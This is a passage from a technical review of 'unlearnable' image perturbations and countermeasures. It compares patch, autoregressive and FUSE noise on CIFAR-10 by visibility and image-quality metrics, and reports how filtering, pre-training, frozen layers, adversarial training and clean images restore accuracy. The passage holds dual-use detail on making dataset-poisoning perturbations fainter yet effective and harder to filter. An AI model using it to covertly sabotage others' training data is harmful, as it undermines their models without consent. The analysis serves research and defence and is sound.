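| Three half-waves across | 7.81 | 1.4 steps | 5.9 times |
| Finest diagonal wave | 68.78 | 16.5 steps | 0.5 times |

All three eight-step patterns have the same L-infinity norm, but one is almost six times the visibility threshold and another is only half of it. Waves of moderate length are more visible than the slowest ones, which helps to explain the ImageNet result, because "low frequency" there included such waves. One of the masks keeps up to 127 half-waves across 299 pixels, and the most visible wave under Deng and Karam's viewing conditions has about 98. The mask therefore keeps the most visible waves while removing much of the detail that people see least.

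The smoothest noise in the April study contains at most half a wave across the whole image in each direction. Deng and Karam say people easily notice even small low-frequency perturbations, but their thresholds don't cover changes this gradual, because an 8×8 block is too small to contain them. A faint tint that fades gradually across a picture may be hard to notice without the original for comparison.

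Visibility also depends on how large the image is when people view it. On the screen that Deng and Karam assume, a CIFAR-10 image would be only a centimetre wide, and researchers usually enlarge such images for display. Enlarging an image sevenfold divides every frequency in it by seven. By the same formula, this takes an eight-step pattern made of the finest diagonal wave from half the doubled threshold to about 2.7 times it, so a perturbation that is invisible at the original size can become obvious when the image is enlarged.

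How visible a pattern is also depends on the photograph. Fur or gravel can hide a faint pattern because the surface already varies in a similar way, an effect called *masking*. A clear sky has little variation, so even a weak edge can stand out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for example, added autoregressive noise to a picture of a horse. They call the noise imperceptible but acknowledge that a close look at the plain background reveals a checkered blue pattern.

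Deng and Karam mention this dependence on the surroundings, but their table uses the same thresholds for every block. The thresholds are also for changes in brightness, whereas patch noise mostly changes hue. With three random bits per patch, only one patch in four shifts red, green and blue in the same direction. The thresholds are therefore only a rough guide to how visible patch noise is.

### The budgets in one unit

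Papers limit perturbations in different norms, which makes their claims about visibility hard to compare. The table converts the budgets for a 32×32 colour image into L2 norms and typical (root-mean-square) changes. It also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image quality in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(3,072/‖δ‖₂²), so it expresses the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for smaller changes.

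| Noise | L2 norm | Typical change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with every value at the 8/255 limit | 1.74 | 8 steps | 30.1 dB |
| Yu and colleagues' original noise | 1.30 | 6 steps | 32.6 dB |
| Noise in the autoregressive study | 1.00 | 4.6 steps | 34.9 dB |
| The same noise at half strength | 0.50 | 2.3 steps | 40.9 dB |

The patch colours in the autoregressive study come from Gaussian random numbers instead of the bits used in the April study, so some patches are much stronger than others. By a rough calculation, the strongest colour value in a 16-patch pattern with an L2 norm of 1 would typically be around 11 steps. Such a pattern has a smaller L2 norm than the April study's patches but can contain a more conspicuous square.

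Two patterns with the same L2 norm can also differ in how they are spread over frequencies. Each square in 16-patch noise fills exactly one 8×8 block. Shifting the whole block by 4.6 steps changes only its lowest-frequency coefficient, by about 37, which is just above the doubled threshold of 34.61. Noise of the same strength that is random at every pixel typically changes each of the 64 coefficients by only 4.6. That is below even the lowest doubled threshold, 6.32, so the random noise should be harder to see.

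### Halving the budget

In the autoregressive study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested how fainter noise affects the attack. They halved the L2 norm of six kinds of noise from 1 to 0.5 and trained a ResNet-18 on each version of CIFAR-10 with the usual cropping and flipping. The table shows final accuracy on clean test images, which was 93.62% after training on clean data.

| Noise | L2 norm 1 | L2 norm 0.5 | Rise in points |
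|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patches | 20.75% | 57.48% | 36.73 |
| 16 patches | 15.75% | 47.35% | 31.60 |
| Random class-wise values | 18.45% | 93.76% | 75.31 |
| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 48.07% | 21.13 |
| Error-maximising | 16.84% | 25.04% | 8.20 |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 14.28% | 2.53 |

At half strength, random class-wise noise became useless, patch noise lost much of its effect, and autoregressive noise lost almost none. With Cutout, CutMix or Mixup added to training, half-strength autoregressive noise still kept accuracy at or below 18.02%, while four-patch noise left it between 66.80% and 67.72%. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, but the differences are too large for small variations to explain.

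The typical change in half-strength patch noise is 2.3 steps, close to Deng and Karam's threshold for a uniform shift, which is about 2.2 steps before doubling. Patches therefore seem to lose much of their effect at about the strength where people would stop noticing them. The comparison is approximate, because patches vary in colour and strength and the formula doesn't account for the edges between them.

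The researchers explain the result for autoregressive noise by its matching filters, which return zero on the noise at any strength. For a photograph x with noise δ scaled by a factor *a*, the response of a filter f_k is

$$f_k*(x+a\delta)=f_k*x+a\,(f_k*\delta)$$

where ∗ stands for sliding the filter over the image. The last term vanishes if the filter matches the noise. For any other filter, it shrinks in proportion to *a*.

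In the earlier example with two classes, the sequence 1, 3, 2, 2.5, 2.25 scored 1 for its own class and 0.5 for the other. Halving every value in the sequence leaves the first score at 1 and raises the second to 0.75, so the correct class still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

This explains why the noise alone can be classified perfectly at any strength. It doesn't fully explain why a network still learns the noise from photographs, where the filter also responds to the picture and the margin shrinks as the noise gets weaker. It also doesn't distinguish autoregressive noise from patches. If a linear detector with no constant terms ranks patch patterns correctly, it also ranks them correctly at half strength, because all its scores shrink by the same factor.

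The response to the photograph probably matters more. An autoregressive filter barely responds to plain areas, so even faint noise can dominate its response there. A patch, by contrast, is a uniform tint several pixels wide, and photographs already contain many gradual colour changes much larger than two steps. This would also fit the smaller loss for 16 patches than for four, since finer squares overlap less with a photograph's slowest and strongest variations.

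Random class-wise noise shows that fine detail alone doesn't make a perturbation effective. This noise has no local rule that repeats across the image, so a small filter can't detect it at many positions. Autoregressive noise has such a rule, and the filters that detect it don't respond to uniform areas. An experiment that varied these two properties separately could show how much each contributes.

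### What image-quality metrics measure

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two images. For windows with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

A score of 1 means the windows are identical. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

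If a perturbation adds eight steps to every pixel of a plain grey window with value 128, SSIM is 0.998. If it adds and subtracts eight steps in a fine checkerboard, SSIM falls to 0.48. The same checkerboard on a textured window with a variance of 1,000 scores 0.97, provided that it is unrelated to the texture. SSIM therefore captures masking, but it almost ignores a uniform tint and heavily penalises fine detail on a plain surface. Deng and Karam's thresholds rank the tint and the finest detail the other way round. (A window that crosses the edge between a lighter and a darker patch does get a low score.)

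LPIPS, another common metric, compares how the layers of a trained network respond to the two images. A lower score means greater similarity. The score depends partly on what the network responds to, which is a drawback when testing whether a pattern can affect a network without people noticing it.

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several perturbations on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their own method trains a generator to produce perturbations that work across the whole frequency spectrum. The table gives four of their six results.

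| Noise | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 38.71 dB | 0.9916 | 0.0311 |
| Yu and colleagues | 34.94 dB | 0.9925 | 0.0252 |
| Game-theoretic generator | 39.21 dB | 0.9960 | 0.0388 |
| FUSE | 39.35 dB | 0.9923 | 0.0163 |

Which noise is least visible depends on the metric. The game-theoretic generator has the best SSIM of the four and the worst LPIPS, while Yu's noise has the worst PSNR and the second-best LPIPS. FUSE's training objective rewards structural similarity, so its SSIM score is not an independent test. When the researchers removed the similarity term from the objective, SSIM fell to 0.9707 and PSNR to 37.17 dB.

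The accuracy and image-quality figures for Yu's noise may describe different strengths of noise. Cai and colleagues say they adjusted every method to a budget of 8/255. The mean squared error of Yu's noise in this comparison was 0.000284, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 0.93 instead of the original 1.30. But the 13.54% accuracy they report for it is identical to Yu's own result with the larger perturbation.

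Yu's noise is closely related to 16-patch noise, but the comparison doesn't include the original patch noise, low-frequency noise or autoregressive noise, and its metrics don't replace a test with people. Deng and Karam judged visibility from example pictures, Cai and colleagues used pictures and metrics, and the autoregressive study shows only sample images, so none of the three tested human viewers. In a suitable test, people would see a clean and a perturbed version of the same photograph, at several sizes and on both plain and textured backgrounds, and say which one had been altered.

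### Which patterns can become fainter

Any added pattern must lose its effect if it becomes faint enough, since the training set then approaches clean data, but how faint depends on the type of pattern. As Cai and colleagues raised FUSE's budget from 2/255 to 32/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images only fell from 11.00% to 8.53%. At 2/255, the perturbation's L2 norm can't exceed 0.43, which is below that of the half-strength patches. They describe the small perturbations as visually indistinguishable from the originals and the large ones as noticeable. Together with the result for autoregressive noise, this is good evidence that a perturbation can work without being as conspicuous as patch noise.

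Deng and Karam found similar evidence in trained networks. They computed universal perturbations, single patterns meant to change a network's answer on as many images as possible. With an ordinary L-infinity limit of 10/255, such a pattern changed a ResNet-50's answer on 84.2% of ImageNet's validation images. A pattern they call nearly imperceptible, restricted to middle and high frequencies and kept within the visibility thresholds, changed it on 91.7%. When they allowed all frequencies, many of the lowest-frequency coefficients ended up exactly at their thresholds, and they infer that the best values for some of these lay beyond the thresholds. The experiment shows that convolutional networks can respond strongly to detail that people barely notice, though it didn't involve training on the patterns.

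The trade-off between visibility and effectiveness seems inherent to patch noise. A weaker tint is harder to see but much less effective. Smaller squares make the pattern finer and harder to see at normal size, but peak accuracy in the April study was much higher with 1,024 squares than with 16. Blurring the edges might make the pattern less visible, since people notice edges on plain backgrounds, but it would remove a feature that small filters detect easily.

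The one-pixel shortcut conflicts even more directly with low visibility, because its search selects dots that stand out. The evidence is too weak to establish a similar rule for smooth low-frequency noise, because the April versions weren't very effective to begin with and the autoregressive study didn't include smooth noise in its half-strength test.

Someone who has the whole dataset may still find a faint pattern easily. Yu and colleagues point out that if a clean original leaks, the learner can subtract it from the published version to recover the pattern, then remove that pattern from every image that shares it. Averaging images can expose a shared pattern without a leak. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically vary by about 60 steps, and averaging the 5,000 training images of a class reduces this variation to less than one step. Even half-strength patches of 2.3 steps should show up as sharp-edged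 squares on the blurry average image. Autoregressive noise largely cancels out in the average because it varies from image to image.

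## From 2023: tests with filters, other architectures and pre-trained networks

Someone training on perturbed images can filter them first, choose a different kind of network, or start from a network already trained on clean photographs. Researchers usually study these steps as countermeasures, but they can also help show what the shortcut depends on. If removing fine detail makes a perturbation harmless, the shortcut depended on that detail. Convolution alone can't explain the shortcut if a network without convolution learns it too.

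### Greyscale and JPEG compression

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), Liu, Zhao and Larson tested 12 kinds of perturbation and found all of them vulnerable to simple image compression. According to *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, greyscale conversion worked against low-frequency perturbations and JPEG against high-frequency ones.

Greyscale conversion usually replaces a pixel's three colour values with the weighted average 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A patch that adds eight steps to red and blue and subtracts eight from green changes this average by only 1.4 steps, while a patch that adds eight steps to all three colours changes it by the full eight. Across the eight possible colours, the typical strength of patch noise falls from 8 steps to about 5.3.

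That loss is modest, so greyscale probably matters more because it makes the pattern stand out less. Red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together in a photograph, so a network that compares the colours can easily detect a faint tint. Greyscale prevents this comparison, and a smooth pattern is then harder to distinguish from the photograph's large, gradual changes in brightness. A fine pattern would still stand out, because photographs contain little fine detail.

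JPEG divides an image into 8×8 blocks, computes each block's cosine coefficients and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of an interval set for its frequency. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the interval is 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. The finest diagonal wave, with a peak of eight brightness steps, has a coefficient of about 33, which rounds to zero if the photograph adds nothing at that frequency. A uniform shift of eight steps changes the lowest-frequency coefficient by 64, or four intervals, so it survives. At quality 10, the interval for the lowest frequency is 80, so JPEG may erase the same shift in one image and enlarge it in another.

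Strong JPEG compression can therefore disrupt patches too. Cai and colleagues combined JPEG with a low-pass filter and trained a ResNet-18 on images with Yu's patch-based noise. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 57.48% at quality 90, 76.57% at quality 50 and 82.03% at quality 10. Unperturbed images compressed to quality 10 gave almost the same accuracy, 82.24%. But JPEG also treats brightness and colour differently, so we can't tell from its success which frequencies held the shortcut. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* makes this criticism and uses a plain cosine filter instead.

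### Sharpening and filtering blurred images

The study's main target is CUDA, which blurs each class with its own small filter. The countermeasure against it first sharpens each image with a 3×3 filter whose centre weight is about 2.5 and whose four direct neighbours are about −0.375. These weights add up to 1, so a uniform area stays the same, while a checkerboard becomes four times as strong. The exact weights vary at random from image to image, so images of one class no longer share the same blur. A low-pass filter then keeps only the lowest-frequency cosine coefficients.

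The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on blurred images.

| Treatment of the blurred images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100-class ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Low-pass filter | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and low-pass filter | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and low-pass filter | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
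| Adversarial training | 44.40% | 34.34% | 38.68% |

The full treatment raised accuracy by about 55, 36 and 40 points. On the ImageNet subset, the low-pass filter alone produced nearly all of the gain. On the two CIFAR datasets, sharpening and filtering each did little alone but worked well together. Randomness added at most six points, less than its prominence in the method suggests.

A low-pass filter discards the fine detail, where the blurred classes differ most, and sharpening restores some of the content that the blur weakened. But for each result the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest test accuracy, so a learner without clean test images might do worse.

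They then applied the treatment to other perturbations of CIFAR-10. Their cut-offs are percentages of the coefficients along each side of the grid, so 10% keeps roughly a 3×3 corner of the 32×32 grid.

| Perturbation | Untreated | Sharpened and filtered | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shortcut | 31.05% | 87.03% | 40% |
| Autoregressive | 18.41% | 67.23% | 20% |
| 4 patches | 14.04% | 23.17% | 10% |

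Autoregressive noise depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, which a low-pass filter breaks. The one-pixel shortcut spreads over the whole spectrum, so a 40% cut-off leaves only about a sixth of its energy. Four-patch noise is concentrated in the low frequencies, and even the lowest 3×3 corner of the spectrum holds about 82% of its energy. No cut-off from 10% to 100% raised accuracy on it above 23.17%. A low-pass filter strong enough to remove this pattern would also remove most of the photograph.

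### FUSE and the claim about high frequencies

Cai and colleagues concluded that earlier perturbations depend mainly on high frequencies. They removed every wave above half the normalised frequency range from perturbed images, then trained networks on the results. If this cut-off is defined the same way as the paper's split between low and high frequencies, it keeps waves that repeat up to eight times across a CIFAR-10 image, which make up about a fifth of all Fourier coefficients.

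The table compares ResNet-18 accuracies for class-wise error-minimising noise, Yu's noise and three other methods, abbreviated TUE, GUE and PUE. GUE is the game-theoretic generator from the image-quality comparison.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-100, unfiltered | CIFAR-100, low-pass | SVHN, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% | 95.93% |
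| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% | 18.25% |
| Yu and colleagues | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% | 22.79% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% | 22.39% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 41.97% | 8.35% | 37.54% | 20.28% |
| PUE | 10.62% | 23.60% | 2.62% | 56.23% | 20.76% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% | 10.98% |

The results suggest that some perturbations depend heavily on high frequencies, but only on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, training on filtered clean images gave 90.41% accuracy. The filter closed 53% of the gap to that accuracy for Yu's noise but only 10% for error-minimising noise. PUE also lost little of its effect on CIFAR-10, but the filter almost completely undid it on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, all the perturbations kept most of their effect.

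The rise for Yu's noise may also be smaller than it looks, because Cai's tests seem to have used weaker noise than the original, which produced the unfiltered figure. If Cai's noise would have given about 24% without the filter, as in the tests by Liu, Chen and Zhang, the filter added about 30 points instead of 41.

FUSE prevents the perturbation from depending on one part of the spectrum. At each step of training its generator, the method sets a random band of frequencies in the perturbed image to zero and requires a surrogate network to recognise the label from the rest. In a simplified notation, the loss for this part is

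$$\mathcal L_{CE}\big(f(\mathcal F^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal F(x+\delta))),y\big)-H(\delta)$$

where 𝓕 is the Fourier transform and M is the mask of zeros and ones. H is the entropy of the perturbation's power spectrum. It is zero if all the power sits at one frequency and about 6.93 if the power spreads evenly over the 1,024 frequencies of a 32×32 grid. Subtracting H therefore rewards a wider spread. A further part of the method trains the network's answers to the low frequencies of each perturbed image to agree with its answers to the high frequencies.

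When Cai and colleagues removed the masking and its entropy term, accuracy after low-pass filtering rose from 10.13% to 57.35%, although accuracy without a filter was still only 11.13%. The generator evidently produced a shortcut in fine detail, which left little pressure to add another at lower frequencies, whereas with masking it had produced a low-frequency shortcut that was enough to ruin training. A convolutional network can therefore rely on shortcuts in either part of the spectrum, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it favours low frequencies.

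### Why patches need their edges

Low-pass filtering weakens patches, which is surprising because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used them partly because they thought networks favoured smooth changes. A rough calculation from the shape of the squares suggests that Cai's filter keeps about 92% of the energy in noise made of independent 8×8 squares. The 8% it removes mostly forms the squares' sharp edges.

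Those edges make the pattern easier to detect because photographs have so little power at high frequencies. Suppose that a photograph's power falls with the square of frequency, and that a detector knows the planted pattern. Each wave then helps the detector in proportion to the pattern's power at that frequency divided by the photograph's. Waves above the cut-off provide about 63% of the total gain, so the filter removes most of what makes the pattern easy to distinguish from the photograph, even though it removes little of the pattern itself.

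A high-pass test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. When Cai and colleagues kept only frequencies above the same cut-off, accuracy with Yu's noise was 9.81%, so the edges of the squares were enough to lower accuracy without their uniform interiors. Clean images filtered in the same way gave a surprisingly high 92.30%, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks trained on high frequencies scored about 20% at best on ordinary photographs. Filtering the test images as well could explain the difference.

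Four-patch noise has edges too, and by the same calculation the filter removes about the same share of its detectability. Its frequencies alone therefore don't explain why it held up so well in the sharpening study. It was also much stronger in that study, with an average L2 norm of 1.72, compared with about 0.93 for Yu's noise in Cai's comparison, so its squared size was more than three times as large. Testing both kinds of squares at the same strength and cut-off would show whether their width matters as well.

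### Networks without convolution

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers and then uses attention to combine information from all of them. In their study of autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained one on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with these results on clean test images:

| Noise | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
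| 4 patches | 20.75% | 35.18% |
| 16 patches | 15.75% | 25.49% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 19.66% |

The transformer was more resistant to all three kinds of noise, but each still harmed it badly, and the three ranked in the same order as for the convolutional network. In Cai's comparison, a transformer trained on clean images reached 72.34% on CIFAR-10, and Yu's noise reduced this to 16.23%. Low-pass filtering raised accuracy with that noise to 51.99%, close to the 54.16% for ResNet-18. Convolution therefore doesn't explain why these patches lose so much of their effect without high frequencies.

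Cai and colleagues also calculated perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested them on the newer ConvNeXt, Swin-T and MLP-Mixer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. MLP-Mixer uses neither attention nor the usual stack of convolutions. It cuts the image into squares and alternates between fully connected layers that mix information across squares and layers that mix it within each one.

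| Noise | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | Swin-T | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 15.39% | 24.37% | 24.22% | 11.71% |
| TUE | 15.35% | 26.29% | 49.79% | 16.46% |
| GUE | 23.66% | 16.77% | 18.64% | 25.28% |
| PUE | 13.06% | 20.07% | 34.23% | 12.52% |
| FUSE | 10.06% | 10.87% | 15.52% | 10.11% |

Error-minimising noise and PUE left MLP-Mixer with lower accuracy than the convolutional ConvNeXt, which suggests that these perturbations don't exploit a bias found only in convolutional networks. The comparison doesn't include clean accuracies for every architecture, so some of the differences may reflect how well each network learns CIFAR-10 from clean images. Even so, all five kinds of noise worked without a convolutional learner.

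Locality could still be a cause, because transformers and MLP-Mixer normally start with local features and weight sharing, as convolutional networks do. Their first step applies the same weights to every square of the image, which is a convolution that moves by a whole square at a time. An 8×8 patch could fill several of these squares with a uniform tint.

A fully connected network would be a better test because it has neither property. Yu's and Zhu's small fully connected networks easily learned the perturbations, but they classified photographs poorly even without them. These results show that a network can learn the label signal without convolution, but not that the signal would displace what a more capable network learns from the photographs.

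Convolution's advantage may be that it detects patterns more robustly. Cropping ruined Yu's separable noise when neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a network that shares weights across positions can cope better with patterns that shift. If so, the exploited bias would be partly specific to convolution, while all these networks would tend to use an easy, perfectly predictive feature.

### Starting from pre-trained weights

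The experiments so far started from random weights, so the network had to learn the planted pattern and the photographs at the same time. In practice, many people start with a network trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. Such a network already has features for recognising objects when training on the perturbed images begins.

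*When Priors Backfire* compares ResNet-18s fine-tuned from different starting weights, with no weights frozen. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on perturbed ones.

| Earlier training | Error-minimising noise | Yu's noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.42% | 13.54% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.33% | 38.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.58% | 60.64% |
| ImageNet | 61.82% | 54.20% |

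Pre-training on the more relevant photographs in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave more protection than pre-training on house numbers. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced the ImageNet-trained layers one by one with randomly initialised ones. Both results suggest that a network that already has useful features can reduce its error without the shortcut.

The learning rate may account for part of the gain. The researchers fine-tuned with a rate of 0.001, well below the usual 0.1 for training a ResNet-18 from scratch, and low rates had helped even networks without pre-training in Zhu's experiments. Fine-tuning on clean images reached only 84.10% accuracy, below the usual 95%, so the training procedure was not the strongest available.

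Using a pre-trained surrogate to make error-minimising noise barely helped, reducing accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%. A method called BAIT worked much better. It puts the pattern for class j on pictures of another class i and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies them as j. For example, the truck pattern must make the network classify a picture of a cat as a truck. In the published training set, each pattern is back on pictures of its own class.

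BAIT reduced the fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. Standard error-minimising noise supports the same label as the picture, so a pre-trained surrogate can predict that label from the picture alone, which leaves little training signal to strengthen the noise. BAIT's pattern has to override the picture because the two point to different labels. The result shows that pre-training makes the shortcut harder to plant but doesn't prevent it.

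### Frozen early layers

A learner can also *freeze* some layers, keeping their pre-trained weights fixed while training the others. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different pairs of the four main blocks in a ResNet-18, then trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images | All layers trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
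|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

The contrast is greatest for autoregressive noise. If the early layers can change, they can learn the small filters that detect the noise's rule, even when they start from pre-trained weights. When those layers are frozen, the network can only use the filters it learned from clean photographs, and accuracy rises to 79.27%. This is good evidence that the shortcut normally forms in the early layers.

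Wang and colleagues explain the effect by frequency. They measured the power of each perturbation relative to that of clean images and found that the perturbations were relatively strong at middle and high frequencies. They argue that pre-trained early layers respond mainly to the low-frequency structure of natural images and so suppress the planted patterns. To follow a perturbation through the network, they used the ratio

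$$\mathrm{PTR}=\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

where Φ(x) is a layer's output for image x. The ratio grew with depth in a network trained from scratch on perturbed images but stayed much lower in one with frozen early layers. In the frozen layers, the outputs for clean and perturbed images also had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

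The images are about as similar before they enter the network, so that similarity isn't evidence of strong suppression. Since CIFAR-10 pixel values vary by about 60 steps, an unrelated pattern of eight steps leaves a similarity of about 0.99. A similarity of 0.98 is even compatible with the pattern having grown slightly relative to the picture. The measurement therefore shows that frozen layers don't amplify the perturbation much, while a network trained on perturbed images does.

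The frequency analysis compares the images and perturbations but doesn't directly measure which frequencies the frozen layers pass. A better test would add patterns of equal size at different frequencies and measure how far through the layers each one persists. The study's comparison leaves out four-patch and smooth low-frequency noise, which would be especially useful to test because the explanation predicts that they pass through the frozen layers more easily than autoregressive noise.

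Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the pre-training. They attached small classifiers to the early layers so that those layers would learn features that identify objects. Increasing the weight of this extra task from 1 to 7 raised accuracy with error-minimising noise from 66.47% to 80.57%, and with autoregressive noise from 63.88% to 73.12%. This supports the idea that what the early layers learn matters, though better object features could help the later layers even if they don't filter out the pattern.

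The researchers then designed perturbations to pass through such layers. Their method keeps the correlations between channels (the separate feature maps in a layer) close to those of a reference network on clean images. When the early layers were pre-trained on ImageNet and frozen, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise and 64.05% for autoregressive noise. Noise calculated for one particular set of pre-trained weights was less reliable. In that experiment, accuracy was 28% when the learner used the same weights but at least 45% when it used others.

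Pre-training protected the learner most when Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They froze its text part and most of its image part, then fine-tuned the rest on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images and 90.44% after fine-tuning on images with Yu's noise. FUSE, which had reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 without pre-training to 9.41%, reduced CLIP's only to 86.24%.

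Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified 79.21% of the test images correctly, so fine-tuning on the images perturbed by FUSE raised its accuracy by seven points. Perturbing a training set can't remove what a network has already learned, and in this case it didn't prevent further learning either.

### Adversarial training and clean images

The answer to the question in the title of *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* depends on what the learner does and which other images they have. A learner who has only perturbed images can use adversarial training, though it is demanding. If its budget is at least as large as the perturbation's, its changes to each training image can cancel the planted pattern or replace it with another class's pattern. The network then has to use features that remain after such changes.

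In Cai's comparison, adversarial training gave 84.99% accuracy with clean images, 84.80% with error-minimising noise, 84.59% with Yu's noise and 83.17% with autoregressive noise. It therefore lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, and it needs much more computation. The one-pixel shortcut again remained effective.

FUSE also remained effective against adversarial training, which left accuracy at 10.80%. This is harder to explain, because FUSE's budget is 8/255 and adversarial training with the same budget should be able to cancel it. Cai and colleagues don't state the budget for this test alongside the results, and their figures for the one-pixel shortcut match those in Wu's original paper, so the comparison may combine different settings. Projection left accuracy at 10.50%, which is also surprising because the paper describes FUSE as class-wise, and ten fixed patterns should be easy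 to project away. Independent tests with matched budgets would make both results more convincing.

Clean images are a much simpler remedy. Cai and colleagues perturbed different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared training on the whole set with training on only the clean images. The table gives the results obtained without a filter.

| Share perturbed | Clean part alone | With error-minimising images | With Yu's images | With FUSE images |
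|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.42% | 92.87% | 92.91% | 92.28% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 87.23% | 86.29% | 84.66% |
| 90% | 82.64% | 85.21% | 85.73% | 82.93% |
| 100% | – | 16.42% | 13.54% | 9.41% |

With 5,000 clean images among 45,000 perturbed ones, the network did at least as well as with the clean images alone. The perturbed images added little, about three points at a share of 90%, and these figures support Yu and colleagues' description of their noise as still effective in a partly perturbed training set only in that sense. In the earlier autoregressive study, perturbed images harmed performance when only 5% of the images were clean, but did very little harm when 40% were.

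The network can't reduce its error on clean images by looking for a pattern they don't contain, so it has to learn the objects. It can use the planted patterns for the other images and still classify clean test photographs well. A low-pass filter also lets it learn more from the perturbed images. When 90% of the training images were perturbed, training on the filtered clean images alone gave a test accuracy of 75.49%. Adding the images with Yu's noise raised this to 85.32%, but adding those with FUSE's noise raised it only to 77.76%, which fits that method's resistance to filtering.

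Mixing helps only if it supplies clean images of the perturbed class. When Cai and colleagues perturbed every bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean, accuracy on clean birds fell to nearly zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. The network had learned to recognise birds by a pattern that clean birds lack, so it assigned clean birds to other classes. Something similar could happen with a person's face if they perturb every picture of it and no clean picture reaches the training set.
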